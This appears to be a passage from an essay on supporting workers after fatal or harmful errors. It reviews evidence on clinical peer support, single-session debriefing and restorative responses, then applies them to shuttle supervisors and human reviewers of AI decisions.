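Staff generally like peer support. According to *Getting by “With a Little Help From My Friends”*, more than 80% of RISE participants were satisfied with it. In *Peer Support Targeting the Second Victim Phenomenon*, High and Forest (2025) found that before a new programme began, only 20% of clinicians thought adequate support was available. After three months and 33 support conversations, 77% reported timely, adequate support.

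Fewer people use these programmes than approve of them. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 recent studies. In one, 85% of respondents said they would use their hospital's programme to support a colleague, but only 66% said they were likely to use it themselves. In another, 11 of the 26 clinicians who applied for counselling outside their hospitals completed all three sessions.

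Satisfaction with support doesn't show that anyone recovered faster. In the only randomised trial of a support programme that Simms-Ellis and colleagues found, staff in the programme and control groups had recovered equally well after six months. A programme modelled on forYOU and another for nurse anaesthetists made no significant difference to scores on the standard questionnaire. Nurses who had used RISE reported more resilience than those who hadn't, but they were also more likely to report some burnout, though this may be only because exhausted nurses were more likely to call.

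Other results look better but are hard to interpret. Kyriakeli and colleagues report that among ten clinicians who completed assessments before and after the outside counselling, the median trauma-symptom score fell from 30 to 16. But most people improve with time, and the study had no comparison group. Only one of the 11 programmes in the review had a comparison group. Intensive-care nurses in that programme, which included mindfulness training, improved by 3.6 points on a sleep scale, while the comparison group improved by 2.0. The two groups came from different years, so something else may have changed in between.

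The randomised trial means that an employer can't assume a helpline has repaired the damage, but it doesn't show that peer support is worthless. People in the control group presumably had colleagues to talk to, and a nurse may be glad of company even if she would have recovered without it. *Promoting the Psychological Well-Being of Healthcare Providers* points out that researchers have to test these programmes without breaching the confidentiality that staff rely on, which will make better trials difficult.

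Simms-Ellis and colleagues consider the evidence for preparing staff in advance stronger. In three studies, teaching people about adverse events improved their knowledge or their confidence in coping, and after one workshop the gains lasted at least four to six weeks. But these studies measured how ready people felt, and people who feel ready may still be devastated when someone dies. Preparation can still help new overseers by teaching them whom to call, since they may be too shocked to look it up after an accident.

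### Debriefing after trauma

Some employers respond to a frightening event with a single debriefing session. A facilitator asks people to go over what happened, what they thought and how they felt, and then tells them which reactions are normal. In 2002 Rose, Bisson and colleagues reviewed 15 trials of such interventions for the Cochrane Collaboration. They found that a single session of individual debriefing did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder or reduce distress.

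Psychological debriefing may do harm. In a trial of burn patients, 26% of those who were debriefed had post-traumatic stress disorder 13 months later, compared with 9% of those who were not. The debriefed patients had been more badly affected to begin with, which may explain part of the difference.

The results may not apply exactly to someone who caused a death, because many participants in these trials were victims of accidents or violence. But there is no obvious reason why going over the event once, soon afterwards, would be easier for a person who has to describe killing someone, so employers shouldn't make it compulsory.

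"Debriefing" can also mean a meeting to establish what happened, and the trials are not evidence against such meetings. Simms-Ellis and colleagues found that clinicians often wanted a debriefing to clarify events, but some of the sessions they got focused on blame.

Many air traffic control organisations and airlines use critical incident stress management, which combines support from trained peers, advice about normal reactions, group meetings and referral to professionals. Since 2021, EU rules have required airlines to give flight crew access to a non-punitive support programme, though it covers any problem that might make a pilot unsafe to fly, such as addiction. Train companies commonly take a driver off duty after a death on the line and offer counselling.

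These schemes have an advantage for operators, because a controller can talk to another controller who knows what it is like to watch two aircraft converge. The debriefing trials don't show whether a whole scheme works, since debriefing is only one part of it, but they are a good reason to rely more on peers and referrals than on a single group session.

### Restorative responses

Some health services have gone beyond peer support and taken a restorative approach to the incident itself. They ask who was hurt, what those people need and who should provide it, before asking who broke a rule. Those hurt may include staff as well as the patient and the family.

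Kyriakeli and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind, evaluated by Turner and colleagues, that combined support for staff, involvement of patients and families, open disclosure and a review of what went wrong. After the scheme began, the service offered staff support in all 19 incidents and disclosure by clinicians in 17, and disclosure took place in 15. The average number of recommendations per review rose from 1.9 to 3.9, and the share with a plan to check that they were carried out rose from 65% to 96%.

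Independent auditors still rated 61% of the new recommendations as weak. The figures also record only what the service did and don't measure whether anyone felt better. But they show that a health service can routinely bring clinicians and families into the same process, which Wojtowicz's proposal would require.

### Helping the worker and fixing the system

Lesaca (2026), in *The second victim label ignores patient safety reality*, accepts that clinicians need support but thinks hospitals use it to avoid harder work. Suppose a night nurse with twice the safe number of patients makes a drug error. Somebody should comfort her, but Lesaca thinks the urgent question is why the hospital allowed that workload. Providing a counselling leaflet costs much less than hiring another nurse. The shuttle company could likewise provide therapy for the supervisor while assigning her replacement six shuttles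 to watch.

The criticism seems right about what hospitals have reason to do, but Lesaca's remedy has its own risk. Lesaca wants people to see the nurse's distress as a predictable response to an organisation's failure rather than her own. The workload may explain and even excuse the error, but she still gave the drug, so if her colleagues describe her distress that way, she may hear what Patricia heard from her friends.

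*The European Researchers' Network Working on Second Victim (ERNST) Policy Statement* (2024) calls for peer support together with changes to unsafe systems and to the law. It overstates the randomised trial's evidence that peer support works. It also recommends decriminalising honest clinical errors "as in civil aviation", which overstates the legal protection in aviation, where a Swiss prosecutor charged the Zurich controller whom a court later acquitted. Its main point is still sound, because an employer can offer peer support and also fix unsafe systems.

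The hospital in Granada does both in one procedure. Its team first asks each worker how they are, then what they think caused the event. The process ends with a list of changes and deadlines. One worker said taking part in the improvements had been very important to them. This makes sense for someone with agent-regret, because preventing the next injury may be the closest they can come to making amends.

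Combining support with investigation is riskier for an operator who might face charges, because the person comforting her is also collecting evidence. The Granada team kept no records of its interviews and kept hospital management out of them. After a fatal shuttle accident, it would be safer if the people supporting the supervisor did not also investigate.

### Adapting this for overseers

The shuttle supervisor may not know whether pressing the stop button sooner would have saved the man. Without knowing that, she can't tell whether to regret a slow reaction or only having sent the shuttle out. So part of the help she needs is an explanation of what the system did, and her employer may be the only one with the data.

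The engineers' findings would be most useful to the operator as a timeline in ordinary language. Suppose the log shows that the man appeared on her screen 0.6 seconds before the impact, and that a command took 0.2 seconds to reach the shuttle. Even if she had pressed the button the instant he appeared, the shuttle would have had only 0.4 seconds to brake. The engineers should add whether braking for that long could have slowed the shuttle enough for him to survive, and how sure they are.

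She should get this explanation even if it is unwelcome. If a competent person would have pressed sooner and saved him, colleagues who hide this are comforting her with a falsehood. Someone outside the company should check the timeline, because the company may gain from making her look slow. She should also get the explanation early, marked as provisional if necessary, since a final report may take years. If the engineers know that the software missed the man but not why, they should say so. Years later, Sullivan was still troubled that nobody could tell him what had caused the false readings.

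Finding suitable peers may be harder. A hospital has hundreds of nurses, but a remote supervisor may work for a contractor with ten staff, and a reviewer of AI decisions may work alone at home. After the crash in Tempe, Vasquez lost contact with her fellow operators, the people who best understood her job. Employers could share a pool of trained peers, much as airlines and controllers draw on people who know the work. Programmes can also move between occupations. *Peer support after clinical incidents in veterinary care* describes vets adopting RISE.

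An operator without colleagues now has more places to turn than in 2017, when Gregory could not find a single self-help book or publicly listed support group for people who had killed someone by accident. Gray founded a support group, Accidental Impacts. Chris Yaw, a clergyman who unintentionally caused a death (Maine Public, 2025), has co-written *Accidental Killing*, a book of advice, exercises and questions for reflection.

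The usual trigger for support also needs to change. Hospitals and railways offer support after an event that everyone present can see. A reviewer who approves an AI system's decisions about loans or medical treatment may learn of the harm months later, in an email about an audit. The email might list forty people whose applications she wrongly let the system refuse, and she may not remember any of them. Nobody will take her off shift or walk her to a quiet room unless her employer counts such an email as an incident. Whoever sends it should ring her first, tell her which decisions were hers and what she could have seen at the time, and ask whether she wants to help put them right.
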